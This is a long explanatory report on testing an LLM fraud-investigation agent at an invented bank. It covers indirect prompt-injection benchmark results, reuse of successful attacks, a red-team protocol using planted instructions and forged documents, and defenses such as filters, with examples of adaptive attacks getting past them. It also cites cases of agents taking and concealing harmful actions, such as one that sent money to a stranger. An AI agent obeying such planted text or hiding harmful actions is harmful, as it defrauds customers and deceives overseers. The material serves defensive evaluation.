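Fraudsters can also learn which cases the agent closes, without writing anything deceptive. Suppose they use ten methods equally often, and the agent always misses one and catches the other nine, so its miss rate is 10%. If they all switch to the method it misses, the miss rate rises to 100%, although the agent hasn't changed.

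### How often hidden instructions work

The largest public test of hidden instructions is a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on agents that call tools, as a fraud agent does, succeeded most often, at 4.82% overall, compared with 2.51% for coding agents.

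These rates exclude most harmful actions that the agent disclosed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the required conditions, including concealment, in about half of those cases. If an agent closes alerts and nobody reads the case files, disclosure doesn't help, so the 16% is closer to the bank's risk.

In other ways the competition made attacks easier than they would be at a bank. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew which action they had to cause. Most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single exchange. They didn't test attacks that build up over several messages, which a customer in a long dispute could attempt.

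Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a later benchmark in which attackers beat Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks in the company's own automated test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts successful attacks from about one in 27 to one in 480. Because the two tests differ, these numbers can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 is safer.

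A model's resistance to attack also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule for tests without failures, that result supports only an attack success rate below about 2.3%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into a chat better than those that arrived through tools and outside content. None of these results show how a bank's agent will handle dispute letters.

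Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer public contest with prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, which are closer to what a bank would deploy.

### Why repeated attempts matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

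If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.2% per attempt, the chance is still 18%. Payment references take almost no effort to write, so a criminal group can easily make 100 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test with strong attacks, and the later benchmark gives figures for two newer models:

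| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rates are lower, probably because successes cluster in the easier scenarios. In the competition, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

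Criminals can reuse attacks that work, so an average success rate per attempt understates the risk. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again, even on the more robust Claude and GPT models. Attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. One participant contributed a whole family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A criminal who finds such a text could put it in a thousand payments the same day. They could also develop it on another bank's agent, or on a private copy of the same model, so that the targeted bank would never see the failed attempts.

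### Testing with altered cases

Gabani found no published protocol that combines several kinds of attack on a fraud-review system, and proposes one in which attackers adapt over repeated rounds. For the invented bank's agent, the test could go as follows, on copies of the tools and records:

1. List every field that an outsider can write to, including merchant names, file names and text inside images. Follow each one through the system, because a case summary that quotes a dispute letter passes the letter's text to whichever agent reads the summary.
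2. Take alerts with known answers and prepare several copies of each: a clean one, one with harmless added text, one with a false document and one with an instruction to the agent.
3. Run every copy and compare the decisions, the tool calls and the evidence cited. Confirm in the trace that the agent read the altered field.
4. Tell the testers what happened and let them revise their text, up to a fixed number of attempts per case.
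5. Keep some attacks, and the people or programs that write them, away from the developers until the final test.

Comparing tool calls matters because an attacked agent can still give the right answer, and a grader who saw only that answer would pass it. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, in a simulated bank. A user asked how much a gift had cost, and a transaction record contained an instruction to send money. The agent sent $10.99 to a stranger, then correctly told the user that the gift had cost $200.

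The copy with harmless text shows whether any extra text changes the decision. Testers should also repeat the clean copy as often as they attack, because the agent sometimes closes a fraud by chance. These are invented results for 200 fraudulent alerts:

| Version of the case | Frauds closed at least once |
|---|---|
| Clean, one run | 8 |
| Harmless text, one run | 9 |
| Hidden instruction, one attempt | 11 |
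| False document, one attempt | 44 |
| Clean, 15 runs | 17 |
| Hidden instruction, up to 15 attempts | 31 |

Compared with 15 clean runs, the hidden instructions caused 14 extra misses among the 31 closed frauds. Comparing the 31 with the 8 from a single clean run would overstate the effect as 23 extra misses. False documents did more damage on the first attempt than hidden instructions did in 15 attempts, so a bank that tested only for prompt injection would overlook this agent's main weakness.

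Some test cases should include a genuine document that clears the customer. Otherwise, an agent could pass by distrusting everything customers send. Other cases should include text planted to make an innocent person look guilty, since anyone can send that person a payment with an incriminating reference.

Developers who see every attack can fix the agent's responses to those attacks without making it safer in general. OpenAI guards against this in its tests of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its safety rules. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker program that had supplied none of the training data. For the same reason, a bank could have an outside team write the final set of attacks.

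Testers should attack the whole system, including its backup models. When a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, an older model can answer it, so Anthropic included that fallback in its prompt injection tests. A bank that tested only the newer model wouldn't know how the older one handles a deceptive letter.

### What each defense guarantees

Defenses differ in whether they make an attack less likely to work or rule out a particular result:

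| Defense | What it guarantees | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text as data | Nothing | Instructions that the model follows anyway |
| Keeping outside text from the model that decides | The text can't instruct that model directly | False values in the fields it receives |
| Limiting permissions | The agent can't exceed its access rights | A wrong closure |
| Requiring support from the bank's own records | Outside text alone can't close an alert | Fraud that also looks normal in those records |
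| Filtering suspicious text | Nothing | Attacks that resemble ordinary documents |

Marking text means putting it between special symbols and telling the model to treat it as data. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested this on older models. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 67.5% of the time without protection and 73.6% with the markers. On Llama 3.3 70B, the markers reduced the success rate from 62.6% to 52.8%. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) describe a payment-fraud agent that receives transaction details as data. They acknowledge that this reduces the risk of prompt injection but does not eliminate it.

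A stricter design uses a separate model to read the letter. That model may return only fixed fields, such as an amount, a date and a reason chosen from a list, and ordinary code rejects anything else. The model that decides the case never sees the letter's wording. An attacker can still influence the fields, so a forged invoice for $6,800 would reach the deciding model as a claimed expense of $6,800.

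Filters try to detect or remove malicious text before the agent reads it. The one in *Indirect Prompt Injections* cut the attack success rate to 16.3% on GPT-4o and 9.4% on Llama, but Llama's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 96.4% to 79.2%. Filters look more reliable against a fixed set of attacks than against attackers who adapt. In an example from *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter removed almost all of the text of one fixed attack, leaving the agent nothing to act on. When the same attack was rewritten as an ordinary-looking bill, the filter let it through unchanged and the agent paid the bill. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers beat defenses with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

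For a fraud agent, the most useful guarantee is probably that a suspect's own words can't get an alert closed. When the agent decides to close an alert, the harness can enforce this by running the alert again without any text from outsiders, and closing it only if the agent reaches the same decision. In the mule case, the agent would find on the second run that money arrived and left within a day, and would escalate. An investigator could then call the travel company. Innocent customers with genuine invoices would wait longer, and the extra runs cost money. If 10% of the agent's 6,000 monthly closures depended on outside text, investigators would receive 600 more alerts on top of their 4,000.

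### Fraud the agent hasn't seen

The bank should separately test how the agent handles fraudsters who learn which cases it closes. Testers can play the fraudsters, seeing only what real ones would see, such as whether a payment went through. They may change the amounts, timing and accounts between rounds. The bank should measure how much money the testers steal as well as how many cases the agent closes, because the agent still limits the loss if they can avoid escalation only by stealing $50 at a time instead of $2,000.

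Another test is to hold out a whole type of fraud, such as account takeovers. Developers would prepare one version of the agent without using any takeover cases in its instructions, examples or thresholds, and a second version with them, then have both investigate the same new takeovers. If recall is 90% for the version that used takeover cases and 72% for the other, leaving those cases out lowered recall by 18 percentage points. Comparing recall on takeovers with recall on other frauds would be less informative, because takeovers might be harder to detect.

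The underlying model's training text almost certainly included descriptions of account takeovers, so this test measures how the agent handles fraud that is new to the bank but not to the model. To test the agent on fraud that is new to both, the bank needs cases from after the model's training cutoff.

Testing on a held-out later period exposes a model to many changes at once, and performance can fall sharply. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) tested a conventional classifier, not an LLM. Its average precision, which summarizes precision across thresholds, fell from 0.925 on the validation data to 0.537 on a later period. Part of that fall may come from the lower share of illicit transactions in the later data. The chance that the classifier ranks an illicit transaction above a legitimate one doesn't depend on that share,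 and it fell less, from 0.977 to 0.853.

There is little evidence on LLM-based systems. Only one of the 18 works on fraud in Gabani's survey dealt directly with changing fraud. A newer study by Tan and colleagues, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Ohio State University, comes closer to the test a bank needs. They replayed 16,140 real payments from a nine-week period in order and revealed the true answers only after a two-week delay. An LLM rated each payment's risk from the payment itself and the customer's recent history. Each week, a second LLM studied the known errors and suggested new rules, and code accepted only the rules that the data supported.

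In the eighth week, a coordinated attack produced 206 small frauds. The LLM's recall on them was 38.4 percentage points higher than that of a conventional classifier trained on earlier data, and the new rules raised the advantage to 41.7 points. Retraining the classifier periodically improved its recall by only 9.2 points. The LLM had no labeled examples of the attack, because the labels would have arrived after the replay ended. On 55 high-value frauds, however, the LLM's recall was 16.4 points below the classifier's. Only the full system with the new rules did better than the classifier on these, by 10.9 points.

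These results are encouraging, but they come from one company and one burst of related frauds. Tan and colleagues publish only differences from the classifier, so outsiders can't calculate how far the LLM's own recall fell on unfamiliar fraud. Among customers with at least three earlier payments, the LLM alone caught 33.1 percentage points more of the stolen money than the classifier, but over all payments it caught 7.6 points less, so fraud from new accounts might evade it. The LLM also makes a single judgment per payment, without the tools or case files of an investigating agent. If the software can't read the LLM's answer, it allows the payment. A bank that expects hostile text should send such cases to a person.

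Two other studies cover parts of the problem. In *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026), LLMs wrote extra rules for an existing fraud detector, and the rules remained useful for seven months. The test used customers whose payments the platform had approved regardless of score, which avoids missing labels for blocked payments. But the LLMs didn't investigate cases. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) reports how well LLMs detect each of several money-laundering patterns in synthetic data. A bank could hold out one pattern at a time, which that study didn't do, and report results the same way.

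A bank can get more direct evidence by testing the agent on earlier waves of fraud. It could pick three waves and, for each, rebuild the agent's instructions, examples and thresholds using only what its staff knew the day before the wave began. The agent then investigates the alerts from the following weeks, and the bank compares the agent's recall on the new fraud with its recall on familiar fraud from the same weeks.

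## Deciding which cases a person reviews

No test can show that an agent will be right about every alert, so the bank must choose which alerts investigators should check. That choice depends on how likely fraud is, what each kind of mistake costs and how many investigators are available.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a review costs $20 and a missed fraud costs $800. If p is the probability that an alert is fraudulent, closing it costs p × $800 on average. The bank should escalate it when

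p × cost of a miss > cost of a review

The threshold is 20/800, or 2.5%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of accuracy. An agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − (review cost / error cost), which is 97.5% here. Both versions assume reviewers are always right. If reviewers catch only 80% of the frauds they see, each review prevents less loss and the threshold rises to about 3.1%.

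Only 2% of the invented bank's alerts are fraudulent, so reviewing all 10,000 would cost $200,000 and prevent $160,000 in losses. Review pays off only if the agent can pick out the riskier alerts. The bank can then choose its coverage, the share of alerts that the agent decides without a person:

| Coverage | Reviews | Frauds missed (of 200) | Fraud among closed alerts | Cost of reviews and misses |
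|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6,000 | 1 (0.5%) | 0.03% | $120,800 |
| 60% | 4,000 | 4 (2%) | 0.07% | $83,200 |
| 78.5% | 2,150 | 10 (5%) | 0.13% | $51,000 |
| 85% | 1,500 | 28 (14%) | 0.33% | $52,400 |
| 92% | 800 | 56 (28%) | 0.61% | $60,800 |

The cheapest option in the table misses 5% of the frauds, above the bank's 3% limit. Choosing 60% coverage instead adds 1,850 reviews and catches six more frauds, at about $6,200 per additional fraud. A bank that keeps the 3% limit therefore treats a missed fraud as far more costly than $800. That may be reasonable, because the $800 excludes the customer's distress and the bank's legal duty to report suspicious activity.

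The table also gives the share of closed alerts that are fraudulent and the share of all fraud that the agent misses, which are easy to confuse. At 85% coverage, the first is only one in 300, but the second is one in seven. Deng's test on online payments has a similar gap. It allowed fraud in at most 2% of automatically approved payments. The method approved 84.4% of payments, and about 1.4% of those were fraudulent. Since only 3.7% of all payments in the test were fraudulent, roughly a third of the fraud went through without review.

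### The cost of freezing the wrong account

The bank's profile prohibits the agent from freezing accounts. If the bank changed that, the agent would have three options. Suppose that freezing an innocent customer's account costs $200 in complaints, compensation and lost business:

| Action | Average cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Close | $800 × p | Below 2.5% |
| Review | $20 | Between 2.5% and 90% |
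| Freeze | $200 × (1 − p) | Above 90% |

Without reviewers, freezing would become cheaper than closing the case at a 20% probability of fraud, where four out of five frozen customers are innocent. The result also depends heavily on the $200 cost assigned to freezing an innocent customer. If a freeze can leave someone unable to pay rent and the bank puts that cost at $2,000, freezing is cheaper than review only when the probability of fraud is above 99%.

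Automatic blocking needs its own evidence. In Deng's tests, the labeled cases supported some automatic approval in all three main datasets, but supported automatic blocking only in the dataset of cryptocurrency transactions.

### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose investigators can review only 1,500 of the 2,150 escalated alerts. If they review the most probable frauds first, the 650 alerts they don't reach contain 18 frauds, compared with about 57 if they review alerts in order of arrival. Even with ranking, the bank misses 28 of 200 frauds, or 14%, which exceeds its limit. Freezing all 650 accounts would be worse, because it would cause about $126,000 in harm to innocent customers to prevent $14,400 in fraud.

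When amounts vary, the bank should rank alerts by expected loss. A 3% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $300, so that alert should rank above one with a 20% chance of losing $400, which is an expected loss of $80.

When the queue is full, each review also displaces another. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove that the best threshold then depends on the backlog. As the queue grows, the system should accept less certain answers from the LLM. They also find that ignoring the queue hurts performance when experts work slowly.

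Average workload can hide peaks. On one of Deng's card datasets, people had to review 46% of payments on average, but all of them in at least 5% of the hours tested. For instant payments, a late review may be useless. *PixSim* treats a payment as settled if no analyst reaches it before the permitted hold ends.

### Testing the agent's probabilities

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 3% of the alerts given a 3% probability turn out to be fraudulent. To test this, the bank groups labeled alerts by stated probability and compares each group's average with its actual share of fraud. These are invented results for another agent:

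| Stated probability | Alerts | Average stated | Actually fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 6,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1% to 2.5% | 1,850 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 2.5% to 10% | 1,650 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Above 10% | 500 | 20.0% | 10.4% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the last two columns weighted by the number of alerts. Here it is only 1.3 percentage points, but the agent still closes the 1,850 alerts in the second row, 74 of which are frauds. Missing those frauds cost $59,200, while reviewing the whole row would have cost $37,000. Testers should therefore look most closely at the groups near the threshold. They also need labels from a random sample of closed alerts, or the first two rows will appear to contain less fraud than they do.

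The bank has to measure discrimination, or how well the probabilities separate frauds from harmless alerts, as well as calibration. If 2% of alerts were fraudulent, an agent that gave every alert a 2% probability would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on airline customer service but not on general research questions.

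### Confidence that an agent states

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asked agents after each step how likely they were to complete the whole task. On simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of success by 12 percentage points during the first ten steps and overestimated it by 42 points during the last ten. An agent running on Llama 3.1 8B overestimated its chance throughout, by 30 points early and 83 points late. The Qwen agent's average confidence in the step where it made its first mistake was 86%.

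These models are small, but the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was also overconfident at every step of a question-answering task. A fraud agent might likewise be most overconfident at the end of a long investigation, when it decides whether to close the alert.

A simple predictor can estimate an agent's chance of success better than the agent does. On the household tasks, a formula that used only the number of steps taken so far gave more accurate probabilities than the Qwen agent and ranked successes above failures more often. On the question-answering task, Gemini ranked successes above failures more often than the formula did, but its probabilities were much less accurate. A bank should make the same comparison, perhaps using the original scorer's risk score as the simple predictor.

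The bank can also recalibrate by replacing each stated probability with the fraud rate observed at that level. When Lin and colleagues did something similar for a Qwen model on the question-answering task, the average error fell from 12.5 to 2.8 percentage points, but the overconfidence late in runs hardly changed. Short and long investigations may therefore need separate corrections. Recalibration also can't improve the ranking, so it won't help an agent that can't tell frauds from harmless alerts.

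Letting the model apply the threshold is also unwise. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models real decision tasks, such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for each case. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. For GPT-5-mini, it was 53%. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so readily that its estimate was above 100%. Neither model size nor family explained the differences.

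Some models made better choices when told that an error cost four times as much as a review. Qwen3.5-9B made the cheaper choice in 62.0% of cases without this information, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% when it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 87.1% with both changes. Newer models may do better, but ordinary code can compare a probability with 2.5% correctly every time, so the harness should make that comparison.

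### Agreement between runs as a substitute

The bank could run the agent several times on the same case and treat agreement as confidence, instead of asking for a probability. Saketos and colleagues tested this with small Qwen models, which answered each question 20 times. Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on school mathematics but nearly useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

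On the medical questions, treating agreement as a calibrated probability led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best method that learned the true accuracy from experts' answers. Agreement also doesn't help detect a scam that the agent misses every time.

Agreement between runs can still be useful if the bank measures how often decisions with a given level of agreement are wrong. If reviewers find fraud in 1% of the alerts that all ten runs would close, the bank can use 1% as the probability of fraud in such alerts. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) takes a similar approach in medicine, basing confidence on how often clinicians have confirmed similar LLM decisions. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to predict whether an LLM's content moderation decision is correct,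 and escalates the decision when that probability is too low. Either method could work for fraud alerts if the bank has enough reliable labels.

### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a threshold directly from labeled cases and doesn't need calibrated probabilities. For the invented bank, it works like this:

1. Choose the error and its limit, such as closing at most 3% of frauds.
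2. Collect frauds that developers haven't used to tune the agent, say 300.
3. For each possible threshold, count how many of the 300 the agent would close. Raising the threshold can only increase this number.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (frauds closed + 1) / (300 + 1) is at most 3%. This allows 8 misses, since 9/301 is 2.99%.

The added 1 allows for the next fraud being a miss. If new frauds resemble the 300, the agent has at most a 3% chance of closing the next one.

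This guarantee is an average over all the sets of 300 frauds that the bank might have drawn. With an unlucky set, the threshold could be too high and the agent could miss 4% or 5% of frauds from then on. It is harder to show with 95% confidence that this agent's miss rate is below 3%. With 300 frauds, the bank could allow only 3 misses.

*CORA* (2026) applies the method to an agent that operates a phone, and the user sets the limit on harmful actions. But *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that checking each stage of a system separately doesn't automatically control the system's overall risk. A bank that sets one threshold for the scorer and another for the agent should therefore also measure how much fraud gets past both.

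The condition that new cases resemble old ones is called exchangeability. It means shuffling the old and new cases together wouldn't change their statistical pattern. Changes in criminals' methods break this condition, and so do selective labels. If the 300 frauds are mostly ones investigators caught, they will be easier to detect than the frauds the bank never found, and the threshold will be too high.

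Deng's method allows for changes in risk by adding a margin that grows as the labels age. The bank has to decide in advance how fast the risk could rise. On the online payments, the method allowed 84.4% automation when the risk was assumed not to change. If the risk could rise each day by 1% of the limit, automation fell to 53.0%, and at 2.5% a day it fell to 5.4%. In one simulation where the true risk exceeded the limit, the method wrongly approved automation up to 61% of the time when the margin was half as large as it should have been. The guarantee therefore depends on the bank's estimate of how fast the risk could rise, and Deng found that past data were too sparse to determine it.

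### Matching cases to reviewers

The methods so far treat all reviewers as equal. Learning to defer also takes into account who would do the review. The system sends a case to a person only if

agent's expected error cost > reviewer's expected error cost + cost of the review

Suppose the agent misses 30% of account takeovers, one investigator misses 5% and another misses 20%. Takeovers should go to the first investigator until that person has no time left that day. If no investigator would do better than the agent on a type of alert, reviewing those alerts adds cost without improving the decisions, however uncertain the agent is.

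The fraud technology company Feedzai built an early test of this idea. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 fraud analysts with different skills, biases and workloads, who reviewed bank account applications. It compared assigning cases at random with assigning them based on each analyst's predicted errors, in 300 scenarios. For mixed teams, random assignment usually worked better. Its cost-weighted error score was about 755, compared with about 780 for the personalized methods and 918 for the model alone. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to learn each analyst's weaknesses.

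A later Feedzai method, presented in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), did better, reducing the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% with teams of nine simulated analysts. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a bank normally has.

A more recent method, by Saketos and colleagues, learns the LLM's accuracy while the system is running, but it assumes that experts are always right and doesn't choose between them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a method that chooses both the expert and which extra evidence to buy. In its fraud example, which is only an illustration, a bank chooses between two prediction models and can pay for either the account's recent transactions or a report on the customer's device.

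None of these studies used real fraud investigators. A bank with a small team would probably gain more from ranking alerts well than from modeling each investigator, especially since people change jobs and learn.

### Fixed triggers

A bank can also send certain cases to a person whatever the agent's confidence:

| Trigger | What confidence can miss |
|---|---|
| Payment above $5,000 | A small probability of a large loss |
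| Customer who is vulnerable or recently reported a scam | Harm greater than the amount stolen |
| Conflicting records | The agent may believe the wrong record and be confident in it |
| Action that the bank can't undo | A warning after the action comes too late |

The first trigger is a simple version of the cost rule. For a $10,000 payment, a $20 review is worthwhile at any fraud probability above 0.2%. The other triggers cover harms or errors that a fraud probability doesn't capture. Lin and colleagues argue that fixed risk tiers can limit the worst harm when an agent's confidence is unreliable. They also stress that a warning must come while recovery is still possible, so the harness should pause before an irreversible action.

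Fixed triggers are easy to explain and test, but they use up reviewers' time and thieves can learn them. Someone who discovers the $5,000 rule can send two payments of $2,600, so the trigger should add up related payments. When investigators are at capacity, each triggered case displaces another alert. If the displaced alert has a 4% chance of being an $800 fraud, reviewing it would have prevented $32 in losses on average. A trigger that brings in hundreds of low-risk alerts can therefore increase total losses.

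The best arrangement is probably to apply a few fixed triggers first and rank the remaining alerts by expected loss. Testers can check the triggers with planted cases, such as a $6,000 payment that the agent classifies as harmless with high confidence.

### Unequal burdens and random reviews

Sending uncertain cases to a person for review can burden some groups more than others. Recent immigrants and young people often have short account histories, which may make the agent less certain about them. Their harmless payments would then wait for review more often. Gabani cites research in which routing by uncertainty distorted fairness, and recommends that evaluations report results by group alongside coverage, risk and cost.

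In the FiFAR simulation, adding people didn't necessarily make decisions fairer. The model alone wrongly rejected one age group about three times as often as the other. Randomly assigning cases to mixed teams of analysts reduced total errors but slightly widened this gap. One personalized method narrowed it slightly. When all the analysts were designed to be biased against older applicants, random assignment widened the gap to four or five times. Because the researchers built these biases into the simulation, the figures don't estimate how real analysts behave. A bank should compare its own groups on how often harmless alerts go to review, how long customers wait and how often the final decision is wrong.

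Finally, the bank should have a person review a random share of the alerts the agent confidently closes, because it needs these reviews to estimate its true miss rate. The cost rule would never select these alerts. In the invented month, only 10 of the 7,850 closed alerts are frauds, so a $20 review of one prevents about $1 in losses on average.

Saketos and colleagues describe a system that learns the correct answers only for the cases it defers to a person. A few lucky early results can make it overestimate the LLM's accuracy. It then stops deferring similar cases, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. To reduce this risk, their method assumes the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence so far, but it can still stop checking after enough good results. Fraud changes, so the bank needs to keep reviewing some cases at random. Random reviews also mean that a thief who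 knows exactly which alerts the agent closes can't be sure of avoiding an investigator.

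## Testing whether human review catches the agent's errors

In the invented month of 10,000 alerts, investigators who checked every escalation perfectly would still find none of the ten frauds the agent missed, because it closed those alerts. Checking escalations protects the 1,960 innocent customers whose alerts were escalated, but it can't lower the miss rate and may well raise it. If investigators recognize only 80% of the 190 escalated frauds, they clear the other 38, and the bank as a whole misses 48 of 200 frauds, or 24%.

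Reviewers can also fail because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. A bank that relies on human review therefore has to test the reviewers along with the agent.

### What each kind of review can catch

| Type of review | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action beforehand | A wrong freeze, closure or report, before it does harm | Actions the agent should have proposed but didn't |
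| Reviewing a case file | Unsupported statements and weak conclusions | Evidence missing from the file, unless the reviewer opens the records |
| Auditing a sample of closed alerts | Missed fraud in the sample | Missed fraud everywhere else |
| Hearing a customer's appeal | Wrong freezes, and thefts the customer has noticed | Money laundering, and any error the customer doesn't know about |

If the agent also needed approval to close alerts, investigators could catch fraud it had missed, but they would have to look at all 10,000 alerts. Auditing a sample of closed alerts takes much less work, but it finds only some of the missed frauds, probably after the money has gone.

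Appeals mostly reveal errors that hurt the customer. A money launderer whose alert the agent closed has no reason to complain. U.S. law also forbids banks from telling customers that a suspicious activity report has been filed about them, so a person wrongly named in one can't contest it. A low number of appeals doesn't prove that few accounts were wrongly frozen, because some customers give up or move to another bank.

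Testers can check the appeals process by giving staff copies of past freezes that turned out to be wrong, then measuring how many they reverse and how long it takes. Whoever hears an appeal should start from the records and shouldn't be the person who approved the freeze.

### Experiments with fraud analysts

Two experiments tested the same three professional fraud analysts on payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's scoring model to classify. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the payment records, then showed them different payments with the model's risk score added. With the score, average decision time fell from 60 to 45 seconds, but accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. The share of frauds caught also fell, from 36% to 25%, although that drop could be due to chance.

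Half the payments in that test were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or reject them. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with the real fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts escalate payments to a senior colleague, and used 500 payments for each version of the display. This time the score raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, mainly because the analysts rejected fewer legitimate payments. They caught about 49% of the fraud with or without the score.

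With the score, the analysts escalated 2.2% of payments, down from 5.9%, and the average time per payment fell from 79 to 51 seconds. These times appear to include ten minutes for each escalation. If so, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating less, and the analysts' own work became only slightly faster.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested explanations that listed the six factors that most influenced the score. The analysts felt more certain and took longer, but their decisions didn't improve. Explanations made from irrelevant factors, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp, led to similar results, even though the analysts could tell that these explanations were poor.

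Both experiments had only three analysts, who saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the changes. A risk score is also much less persuasive than an agent's written case file. Still, the analysts missed about half the fraud even without a score, so a bank shouldn't assume its reviewers are right. The opposite effects on accuracy suggest that a test needs a realistic fraud rate and the same choices reviewers have at work.

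There is less evidence on agents that explain their decisions. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an agent that could depart from a classifier's verdict and justify doing so. It found that a coherent rationale created misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgment. It recommends studying people's reliance on a system's decision separately from their reliance on its explanation.

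### How people respond to wrong suggestions

Larger experiments outside fraud show more clearly which errors people miss. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and scored each person on seven of them, four of which were wrong. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the reporting rules to spot.

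If the agent invents a phone call in a case file, the error should be easy to catch because the reviewer can check the call log. A wrong conclusion drawn from true facts is probably harder to catch. A bank that tested its reviewers only on invented calls would overestimate how many of the agent's errors they catch.

Participants also rejected fewer suggestions when each rejection required them to supply the correct figure. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bank could see a similar effect if reviewers can approve a closure with one click but must justify a rejection in writing. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

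The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of the AI label. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI. A list of right and wrong answers showed that the exercise deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

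When the existing mark was too low, the teachers' own marks differed from the correct mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had graded the exercise. The gap was 22% larger if they thought an AI had graded it. When the existing mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. If investigators behaved the same way, they would be more likely to accept an unfair suspicion from an agent than from a colleague. However, each teacher graded only one exercise, with no time pressure and the answers already marked, so the study is weak evidence of how investigators would behave.

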